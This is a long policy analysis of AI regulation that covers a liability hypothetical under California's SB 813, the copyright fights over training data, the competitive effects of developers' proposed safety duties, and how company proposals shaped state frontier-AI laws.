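Under the first version of SB 813, the certificate would defeat the claim whether or not a person had directed the attack, because the engineers' delay was not intentional misconduct. The power companies or their insurers would bear the loss. Under the amended version, the engineers' messages about the delay would probably overcome the presumption of due care, and the court would then decide the case much as it would have without the certificate.

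Under Anthropic's framework, neither the certificate nor compliance with federal rules would by itself be a defence. The developer's published risk report could help either side. If it described the safeguards as hard to get around and the developer's engineers knew they were not, the report would be strong evidence against the company.

Keeping ordinary liability gives victims a chance of compensation, but the power companies might still lose. They would have to prove that the delay caused the damage, and the developer could blame the criminals or the power companies' own poor security. If a jury put 30% of the blame on the developer and state law limited its payment to that share, the developer would owe $600 million.

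OpenAI's proposal to Newsom would not have affected this lawsuit, because it concerned only compliance with the state's safety rules. The preemption clause OpenAI proposed in 2026 could greatly affect the lawsuit if Congress adopted the wording without protecting injury claims.

### Whether protection makes people safer

Economists usually defend liability as a way to make companies take account of harm to other people. Suppose a $5 million fix to the weakness would have reduced the chance of the $2 billion attack by one percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million, so the fix is worthwhile. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would make it, while one with complete immunity would save nothing in damages and would need another reason to act, such as conscience, reputation or some other law.

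Liability can also be too weak. If victims would recover only a tenth of their losses on average, the fix would reduce the developer's expected liability by $2 million, which is less than the fix costs. A start-up with $300 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much damage it causes, so the fix would save it at most an expected $3 million. Both problems are reasons to require testing or insurance in addition to liability.

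The California committee's staff added that certification could discourage companies from looking for new dangers. Once a model was certified, its developer would gain little from further checks. A company using the model might prefer not to investigate, since finding a problem and ignoring it could look like intentional misconduct. Certifying bodies competing for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards.

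The best argument for shielding developers from liability is that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to society. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that did much more good than harm. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a company can't easily insure against a risk that nobody knows how to estimate. Lehane warned in his letter that a liability regime could drive smaller developers out of California.

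Vaccine makers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits led several of them to stop production. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against them, but it also created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines. SB 3444 included a similar restriction but no compensation fund. An AI law could limit developers' liability but require them to pay into a common fund, so that victims would not bear the cost of that limit.

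Another argument is that companies will report more problems if they don't fear the consequences. American aviation offers some support for this. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a programme run by NASA have generally avoided penalties from the aviation regulator, and the programme has collected a great many reports. But the programme doesn't protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits after a crash. Anthropic proposes a limited protection of this kind, which would exempt incident reports from public records laws.

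There is also evidence that less liability can sometimes reduce accidents. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents then became less likely, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer sue took more care, for example by flying less. But this effect depended on the people at risk being able to protect themselves. A power company can improve its own security, but its customers can do little to prevent an attack that cuts off their electricity, and neither can repair an AI model's safeguards.

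## Training data and copyright

Authors, publishers and artists have sued most of the large developers for copying their work without permission to train models, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the White House to back their right to train on copyrighted work without permission. The administration later supported them, but neither it nor Congress has changed the law, and the courts have issued mixed rulings.

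In the United States, the companies rely on fair use, a rule in the Copyright Act that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, which does something new with the work instead of substituting for it, is more likely to qualify as fair.

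Many other countries have a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works to search them for patterns by computer. The European Union allows this for any purpose unless the owner opts out, though owners can't block copying for research by universities and similar bodies. Under such an exception, a company can know beforehand what it may copy, whereas a company that relies on fair use may not find out until a court rules.

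### The requests of March 2025

OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from works and don't replicate them for the public, so training is fair use. Lehane made four requests on the company's behalf. The government should:

- work to prevent other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies;
- assess how much data American companies can get, and whether other countries restrict their access;
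- open up more government data;
- monitor court cases and weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

OpenAI's list of requests does not include a statute, although Lehane complained that US law does not clearly protect AI training. Columbia Journalism Review reported that both OpenAI and Google wanted Congress to codify a right to train, which fits Lehane's complaint better than OpenAI's list.

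Google defended "balanced copyright rules", including fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*. One reason it gave, in a passage that Columbia Journalism Review quoted, was that such exceptions avoid "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners.

Meta made the boldest request, asking the administration to declare that training models on "publicly available data" is "unequivocally fair use", as quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Trump sides with Big Tech in AI copyright debate* (2025). Platformer reported that Meta wanted President Trump to do this by executive order. Such an order can state the government's view, but it can't amend the Copyright Act or determine how judges apply it. The phrase "publicly available" is also very broad and could include pirated novels that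 anyone can download.

| | Statute | Executive action | Pressure on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not among its four requests | Intervene in court cases | Asked for |
| Google | Reportedly wanted one | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta | Not reported | Declare training fair use by executive order | Not reported |

Press accounts of Anthropic's and Microsoft's submissions mention no request about fair use, though Microsoft asked for access to public data. Both companies have argued for fair use in court and may have preferred to make the argument there. Anthropic was already defending a lawsuit by authors in March 2025. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* covers a case in which Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI.

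### The argument from competition with China

OpenAI's Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies lose fair use while their Chinese rivals keep "unfettered access to data". He added that American authors would gain little, since Chinese companies would train on their copyrighted work regardless of the law.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that American companies would go without the data, when they could instead pay for it. Casey Newton of Platformer thought it "absurd" to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if its companies had to license data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the largest developers could afford to license a great deal of data.

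A start-up could not afford licences, and the US Justice Department later made this the centre of its own economic argument. It warned in a September 2026 court filing that probably only the largest technology companies would have the money for licences, which would leave them with an "oligopoly". This objection is more serious than the one about China, but a law could set fees as a share of revenue, so that a new company would pay little until it had customers.

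### Britain's consultation and Google's 2026 proposal

Britain allows text and data mining without the copyright owner's permission only for non-commercial research. In late 2024 its government consulted on extending this to any purpose, with an opt-out for owners and a duty on developers to be more open about their training data. Google (2025) considered a broad exception with no opt-out the most competitive choice, but accepted that owners should have "choice and control". It therefore supported the government's plan, but wanted lighter transparency rules and an additional exception for commercial research.

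On the second change, Google didn't say in its summary whether copyright owners could opt out of commercial research. They can't opt out of the existing research exception. If the same rule applied to commercial research, a company might be able to study work that its owner had withheld from training.

OpenAI was less willing to accept an opt-out. In its March submission to the White House, it said that the British plan would create the same barriers to AI development as the European rules, and that unpredictable access to data hurt small new companies most. Google had more to gain from compromise in Britain than in the United States. Even an exception with an opt-out would have allowed more than current British law, whereas a compulsory opt-out in the United States would restrict some uses that the companies believe fair use already permits.

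Google's June 2026 paper proposes a voluntary opt-out for the United States. Google compares training on public web pages to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery, and wants fair use to keep protecting such training. It says responsible developers should still let website owners refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors should leave alone. Google would pay for some material by agreement, and says it already pays for access to specialised content that isn't public. Under its proposal, if a model's output copies an existing work, the work's owner could report the output and have it removed.

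A newspaper could use this opt-out fairly easily because it controls its own website, but a novelist can't edit the robots.txt file of a site that hosts a pirated copy of her book. The opt-out also comes too late for models already trained on a work. Google has little reason to pay for public pages if it can use them free, unless an owner's refusal would make it lose something valuable, such as up-to-date news.

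Google wants copyright law to focus on AI outputs. It supports technical safeguards against reproducing training material, but opposes automatic filters that would judge whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work. Its opposition to filters is sensible, because software can't reliably tell imitation from parody. But focusing on outputs would not help authors who object to their work being copied for training.

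### The reply from authors and publishers

Platformer reported that more than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies should negotiate licences "just as every other industry does". The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents news publishers, answered the competition argument by describing strong copyright as an American advantage over countries with weaker protection and smaller creative industries.

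The best evidence for this side is that developers already buy licences. Pritt (2025), a lawyer for authors, told senators in written answers that licensing for AI training was happening "on a large scale", and that Meta did it in some circumstances. Pritt also testified to a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had pirated books to avoid what Dario Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog", and that Mark Zuckerberg had made the decision to pirate books at Meta.

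These deals show that a company can license a large publisher's archive, but not that it could license the whole web, which has millions of owners, many of them hard to find. Radio stations have long dealt with a similar problem by paying collecting societies, which divide the money among songwriters. Something like this could work for books and journalism, though it would be harder for blog posts and forum comments.

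The US Copyright Office took a position between the two sides in a May 2025 report. It found that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. According to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, the report also said that using huge amounts of copyrighted work to produce commercial output probably isn't fair use, especially if the company got the work illegally. Judges can consider the report but don't have to follow it. The administration tried to fire the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, that same month.

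### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought.

Anthropic then settled the piracy claims on roughly 500,000 books for about $3,000 each. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic was paying for the way it got the books, though Mills calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Buying one copy of each book at $20 would have cost about $10 million. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys its books may train on them, and each author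 earns the royalty on a single sale.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, but he stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful. He was most worried about market dilution, which he thought could defeat fair use. For example, a model trained on romance novels might let people produce thousands of new ones a day, and readers might then buy fewer novels by human authors, even if none of the new ones copied a sentence. Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, compared this concern to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

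Market dilution may decide many of the remaining cases, because developers can stop using pirated books but can't easily stop their models from competing with authors. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that book publishers have made market dilution central to new lawsuits against Google and Meta. In March 2026, Meta was also still arguing that fair use excused its sharing of pirated books with other BitTorrent users while it downloaded them, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

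The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS's contractor wrote training questions using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

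Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens companies like OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) presents the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. A chatbot that summarises news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper looks more like ROSS than a model that writes software does.

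The case also counts against Google's focus on outputs. ROSS's search engine showed users only passages from public-domain judicial opinions, but the company lost because of what it had copied for training.

The ruling binds federal courts in only a few states, not including New York, where the most important case is pending. Judge Sidney Stein is considering lawsuits there by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

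### Which requests succeeded

The White House moved slowly towards the companies' position. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 didn't mention fair use, which Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called a "surprising snub" to the industry. In his speech presenting the plan, Trump said that paying for every article or book was "not do-able" (TheWrap, *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay*). Officials then said that courts should decide (Publishers Weekly, *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law*, 2025). In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration called training on copyrighted material lawful but still left the question to judges (IPO, *White House AI Policy Framework*, 2026).

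On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department went further and urged Judge Stein to find that training is fair use. It called the market dilution theory "deeply flawed", dismissed Perlmutter's view in a footnote, and repeated the argument that paid licensing would disadvantage American companies against foreign rivals. Axios reported that the filing surprised key federal agencies.

| Request | Result by December 2026 |
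|---|---|
| OpenAI: intervene in court cases | Met, in OpenAI's own case |
| OpenAI: keep foreign copyright rules off American companies | Largely unmet |
| Google: protect training through fair use | Supported by the administration, left to the courts |
| Meta: declare training fair use by executive order | Not met in that form, though the administration has stated the same view |
| Google: a British exception for commercial training | Not met |

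OpenAI got almost exactly the intervention it had asked for, but its submission wasn't the only possible cause. In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, had also asked Trump to involve the Justice Department in copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

The companies did worse abroad. Copyhype noted that Britain dropped its preference for an opt-out exception in March 2026, after protests from musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa. The European Union kept its opt-out. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, cites a passage in the EU AI Act meant to keep developers from gaining an advantage by training under looser rules elsewhere. A favourable ruling in New York would therefore not settle what OpenAI must do to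 sell its models in Europe.

Bills in Congress have mostly favoured authors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission, and a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would have declared that unauthorised training isn't fair use, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Neither appears to have become law. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, who supports fair use for training, advised the White House to be ready to act if the courts rejected that position. If OpenAI loses in New York and on appeal, it will probably need a statute permitting such training, which it left off its list of proposals in 2025.

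## What each proposal would change for its author and for rivals

Critics of the blueprints say that companies ask for duties they already carry out and for rules that would hurt their competitors. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Three questions help to check the charge against each proposed duty:

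- Does the author of the proposal already do it?
- Would it cost rivals more than it costs the author?
- Could it stop the author from selling its own product?

A duty can look self-serving and still be a good rule. Requiring a company to continue a voluntary practice prevents it from quietly stopping, and a safety rule should burden a careless company more than a careful one. But self-interest alone does not explain well why a company would propose a duty that could take its own model off the market.

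### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

The question about costs comes from antitrust economics. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a large firm can weaken its competitors: selling at a loss until they give up, and raising their costs. Selling at a loss is expensive and may not work. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if none of them leaves, because competitors with higher costs produce less. One example is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the large firm almost nothing. Raising rivals' costs is profitable if it increases the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it increases the firm's own cost per unit.

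Suppose a law makes every developer pay $5 million a year for an audit. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a company with $100 million would spend 5%. If the small company had been earning a profit of $4 million a year, it would lose $1 million a year and might close. If the large company then won half of the small company's sales and kept 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it would gain $15 million a year, three times the cost of its own audit.

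Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that in a wide range of economic models, a firm can profit from higher fixed costs even if its own rise as much as its rivals', or more, as long as the increase drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. Their analysis does not count any safety benefit from a rule that raises these costs.

Anthropic's 2026 framework would exempt the small company in this example. A developer just above its size thresholds would spend at most 1% of its AI revenue, or 0.5% of its research budget, on the same audit. A fixed cost of this size would therefore do little to disadvantage the companies Anthropic wants to cover. It could matter more under Google's plan, which has no size test and could cover a start-up with very little revenue.

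### What compliance costs

Few figures exist for the real cost of these laws, and none is very reliable. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) article *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which the article compared to a full-time employee. At $200 an hour, that would be about $214,000 to $562,000, or roughly 0.1% of revenue at most for a company that earns $500 million. An earlier AEI article by the same writer, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". An estimate in hours also leaves out what a company loses if a rule delays a release.

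Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives no figure for the cost of compliance. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that dealing with the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites two estimates for the EU's AI Act as a whole, one of up to €400,000 for some systems and models and the other of up to 17% on top of development costs. These would differ widely for a frontier developer, since 17% of a $100 million development cost is $17 million.

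A rule's effect on competition depends more on the cost it adds for each company than on its total cost. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only. Meta is not on the list. A company that already follows the code would pay little extra to meet a similar American duty, while a newcomer would pay the full cost.

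*Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests delaying some rules until AI can do most of the compliance work, which would help smaller firms. Delay could suit rules that mainly require paperwork, but it would be a poor fit for independent reviews, which are valuable because someone outside the company does them. Delaying those reviews could leave dangerous models unexamined.

### Eight duties compared with existing practice

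In the table, Google counts as the author of Hassabis's proposal, although the company has not adopted it.

| Duty | Does the author already do it? | Would it cost rivals more? | Could it stop the author's product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Yes, and California requires it | Slightly, for newcomers | Only if the company's own framework says so |
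| Risk report every six months (Anthropic) | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, for companies that publish less | Not by itself |
| Annual procedural audit, findings confidential (Google) | Not as standard practice | Slightly, for newcomers | No |
| Independent review, findings published (Anthropic) | In part | Yes, for companies with weak safeguards | Yes, if the law includes a power to block |
| Federal test before release (OpenAI) | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, for companies without a testing agreement | No, but it could cause a delay |
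| Power to block dangerous models (Anthropic) | No | Yes, for open-weight developers | Yes |
| Compulsory pass before US release (Hassabis) | No | Yes, for open-weight and foreign developers | Yes |
| Ban on federal use of unevaluated models (OpenAI) | Its models already go through federal tests | Yes | Only if it skipped an evaluation |

The critics are mostly right about safety frameworks. Google itself noted that most frontier developers already have one.

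Requiring audits would change more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found few outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardised external audits. An audit requirement would therefore be new for OpenAI and Google, although Illinois will require them to have audits from 2028.

OpenAI described developers' existing work with CAISI as one foundation for a federal law. Compulsory testing would therefore change less for OpenAI than for a company like Meta, which NIST's announcements of testing agreements do not mention. But OpenAI could no longer withdraw from testing, and it would have to publish bad results.

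Anthropic already publishes risk reports under its voluntary safety policy, and outside evaluators have reviewed some of them. A law would stop Anthropic from choosing when to allow a review and how much the reviewer may see.

### Duties that could cost their authors

The power to block that Anthropic proposed is the clearest example of a measure that could hurt the company asking for it. Anthropic's models are among the most capable, so they would probably be among the first to prompt concerns, and the company proposed no exception for itself.

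How much this would burden Anthropic depends on the final law and on the alternative to it. The June framework also permits a law that relies on fines, and the bill that leaked in October would have made the power difficult to use. According to ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), published in August, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer might prefer a blocking power with written grounds and a right of appeal. This can't have been Anthropic's reason for its June proposal, though, because it published its framework two days before the government made it withdraw its models.

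Hassabis's compulsory test could keep Google's Gemini models off the American market. Nothing in Google's own paper clearly could, except perhaps the later audits against technical standards. Even the paper's annual audits may be optional, because *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes them as "voluntary". Of the three company proposals, Google's would therefore burden its author least. OpenAI's would burden OpenAI more, mainly through delays and bad publicity, but the company could still release any model it wanted.

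### Published and confidential findings

Google's reasons for keeping audit reports confidential justify withholding trade secrets and instructions for bypassing a safeguard, but they don't justify hiding that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

Google's plan could reduce the company's own disclosure duties. If a federal law based on the plan displaced the Illinois audit rules, which require a public summary, Google would have to disclose less from 2028 than it otherwise would.

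Anthropic's proposal would require the company to let its evaluator publish any disagreement about the level of risk. A critical review could put off customers or become evidence in a lawsuit. The requirement would hurt rivals with worse safeguards more, but that is a legitimate effect of a safety rule. Under OpenAI's proposal, the results of federal tests would be public, but the separate assessments of recursive self-improvement would go only to CAISI.

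The same disagreement came up in Massachusetts. Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent testing every six months and public reports on the findings, and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. In July OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. By September, Lehane was listing independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI had supported. But an audit can be narrower than the testing Anthropic wanted, and need not lead to a public report.

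### OpenAI's ban on unevaluated models in government

Some clauses would mainly affect companies other than the one proposing them. For example, OpenAI proposes banning unevaluated frontier systems from federal government computers. In sensitive settings, agencies also could not buy products that rely on such models. OpenAI's stated reason is that systems used in government should meet suitable security and safety standards. This is reasonable, since an AI system in a government office may handle secret or personal information.

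The clause would be easy for OpenAI to satisfy and could help it win contracts over companies that have not arranged an evaluation. It could be especially burdensome for contractors that use open-weight models, because OpenAI wants evaluators to examine each system "as deployed", with its safeguards, instead of the model alone. OpenAI could have one version of ChatGPT evaluated for many agencies, while ten contractors running the same open model with different safeguards might need ten evaluations.

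The government could reduce the burden by evaluating the open model once and then checking only what each contractor had changed. It would also need to define what counts as a recognised evaluation. Khan's markup for the Institute for Security and Technology lists this ban among the requirements that rely on methods nobody has yet developed.

### Anthropic's reporting of distillation

Anthropic's plan for large developers to warn the government and one another about unauthorised distillation (training on the outputs of another company's model) would mainly affect its rivals. Amodei gave the security reason for the plan in a July post for Anthropic. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so Chinese companies can use it to partly make up for their shortage of advanced chips. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier.

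Anthropic would lose nothing from this duty and could gain a lot, because distillation lets rivals benefit from its work cheaply. The framework creates ways to report distillation but no penalty for it. In the July post, Amodei went further and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

The main difficulty is telling an attack from ordinary practice. Developers often use one model's outputs to improve or test another, and a customer who sends millions of questions may have a good reason. If Anthropic wrongly reported a start-up to every other large developer, the start-up could lose access to all the leading models, and Anthropic does not propose a way for the start-up to contest the report. Supporters of open models also told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on independently developed models.

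### Tests for foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis included foreign and open models in his test. The safety reason is that models can give the same help with a weapon wherever they come from. Exempting open models would also leave out the models that are hardest to control after release.

A rule that treats all models alike can still be much harder on open ones. The developer of a closed model can pass a test by adding a filter that blocks dangerous questions. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a careful tester would have to consider what the model could do without them. The power to block in Anthropic's proposal has a similar problem, because the developer of an open model can't recall downloaded copies.

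Anthropic's proposed reporting rules could burden open-weight developers too. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised, malicious changes to a model's weights. At a closed company, this would usually mean a serious break-in, but with an open model it might include a stranger removing the safeguards from their own copy. Congress could avoid a large number of reports by specifying which changes to a published model count as incidents.

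Enforcement against foreign models is harder. The United States can't stop a Chinese developer from posting a model online, but it can stop American companies from offering or using it. Such a ban would protect American developers from competition but do little about criminals, who would download the model anyway. Amodei made both points when he argued against banning Chinese open models. He still wants mandatory tests for open and closed models. These positions are compatible if a safe Chinese model can pass, but the penalty for failing might be the kind of ban he considers ineffective. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons.

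### The objections in the open letter

The dispute became public in July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. As officials considered restrictions, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three most prominent companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

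The signatories argued that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and spare customers from depending on one supplier. Researchers can inspect open models for flaws, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders can't see. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The signatories admitted that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying.

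Many of them also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them on. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, any more than Anthropic's interest in selling closed models makes its arguments wrong.

Signing the letter committed OpenAI to very little, because the letter doesn't name a bill or rule out mandatory testing. Lehane later wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, which is reassuring for developers of smaller models. But he also expected open models to approach the frontier as it then stood, and OpenAI has not explained how its framework would treat a model that did.

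Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The answer may depend on the danger, since a company can use an open model to find and fix a flaw in its software within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a virus does to spread. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. If those methods work, an open model could pass the same test as a closed one without relying on safeguards that users can remove.

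## How far company proposals have shaped law

A company's self-serving request can harm rivals only if a government acts on it. By December 2026, three states had enacted frontier safety laws and members of Congress had written several proposals. Much of the content of these laws and proposals resembles what companies had asked for. But companies and legislators read the same research, react to the same accidents and borrow from the same older laws, so the resemblance does not show that one persuaded the other.

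### What would show influence

Four kinds of evidence would make a stronger case:

- The company made its request before legislators wrote the provision.
- The two texts share unusual wording, figures or structure. Anyone might choose a threshold of $1 billion, but two people rarely write the same odd sentence.
- No other source, such as an earlier bill or an expert report, explains the provision as well.
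- Letters, meetings or the legislators' own statements show that the request reached them.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a rare case with most of this evidence. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. In August Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, made changes on both points. These changes weakened enforcement and reflected Anthropic's influence. Other companies also wanted a weaker bill, but Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's amendments.

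Companies can influence law in ways that its wording doesn't show. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what outcomes would count as regulatory capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

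The study is small, and it counts how many experts mentioned each channel of influence without measuring how well the channel works. It also cannot show that a company influenced a particular clause. But if agenda-setting matters as much as the experts thought, comparing company proposals with the text of laws will miss part of the companies' influence.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the companies sent their requests. The plan called for faster permits for data centres, more AI in government, voluntary federal testing and support for open-weight models, each of which at least one developer had wanted. OpenAI and Google did not get the preemption they had asked for, which only Congress could provide. Instead, the plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. It did not propose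 mandatory testing, which Anthropic had raised as a possibility, and it left out fair use.

The companies sent their requests directly to the government before the plan was released, but the administration already wanted much of what they asked for. In January, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI, and in February, Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but several of its rivals could have made the same claim about theirs.

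Requests that the administration did not already favour are a better test of company influence. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. In April the government began requiring a licence to sell it to China, which looked like a success. But in July, about a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government would let sales resume.

OpenAI's request for a single federal contact is more likely to have shaped policy, since the commerce secretary gave CAISI that role in June 2025, in wording close to OpenAI's. Other developers and trade groups had also wanted to keep the institute, so the industry as a whole probably had more influence than OpenAI alone.

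### The origins of California's SB 53

Anthropic published its transparency framework on 7 July 2025. Two days later, Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53, until then mainly a bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to require large developers to publish safety plans. The framework may have influenced this change, but the timing alone does not establish that. Anthropic later became the first major developer to endorse the bill.

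Wiener credited the expert group that Newsom had asked for advice. Bommasani and colleagues had published the group's draft report in March and the final version on 17 June. The report's principles cover more of SB 53 than Anthropic's text does, though the group did not argue for any particular bill.

| Feature | Anthropic, July 2025 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
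| Public information on safety practices | Detailed requirements | General principle | Detailed requirements |
| Reports of serious incidents | Absent | Recommended | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Indirect, through a ban on false statements | Recommended | Required |
| Outside evaluation | Absent | Recommended | Companies must describe their use of it |

SB 53's wording also suggests that the experts influenced it. Its opening findings praise the group's principles and repeat the first almost word for word, a sentence about "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its material risks.

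Anthropic's text matches the law more closely in detail, particularly on what a safety plan should contain. But the earlier SB 1047 also called for developers to write and publish a safety protocol. Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering similar bills that would also require annual outside audits. New York's legislature passed its bill in June, a month before Anthropic published its framework.

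Most of SB 53 therefore more likely came from the experts and Wiener. Anthropic had called for a law of this kind in October 2024, so it could have influenced them. Its endorsement may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, though that would not make Anthropic a source of the bill's text.

### Company practice as a model for the states

The companies' own safety policies shaped the state laws more than their proposals did. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three policies describe dangerous capabilities, ways to test for them, and safeguards to apply when a model has them. California, New York and Illinois require frameworks with much the same structure.

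The order of events is consistent with company policies having influenced legislation, the structure is distinctive, and legislators could read the policies online. CSIS compared state bills with international rules and companies' voluntary frameworks, and found growing agreement on the broad approach but continued disagreement over definitions and scope.

Governments and nonprofits helped companies create the industry practice that later laws copied. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, for the main ideas behind its policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, after Wiener had introduced SB 1047, governments obtained promises from 16 companies to publish similar frameworks.

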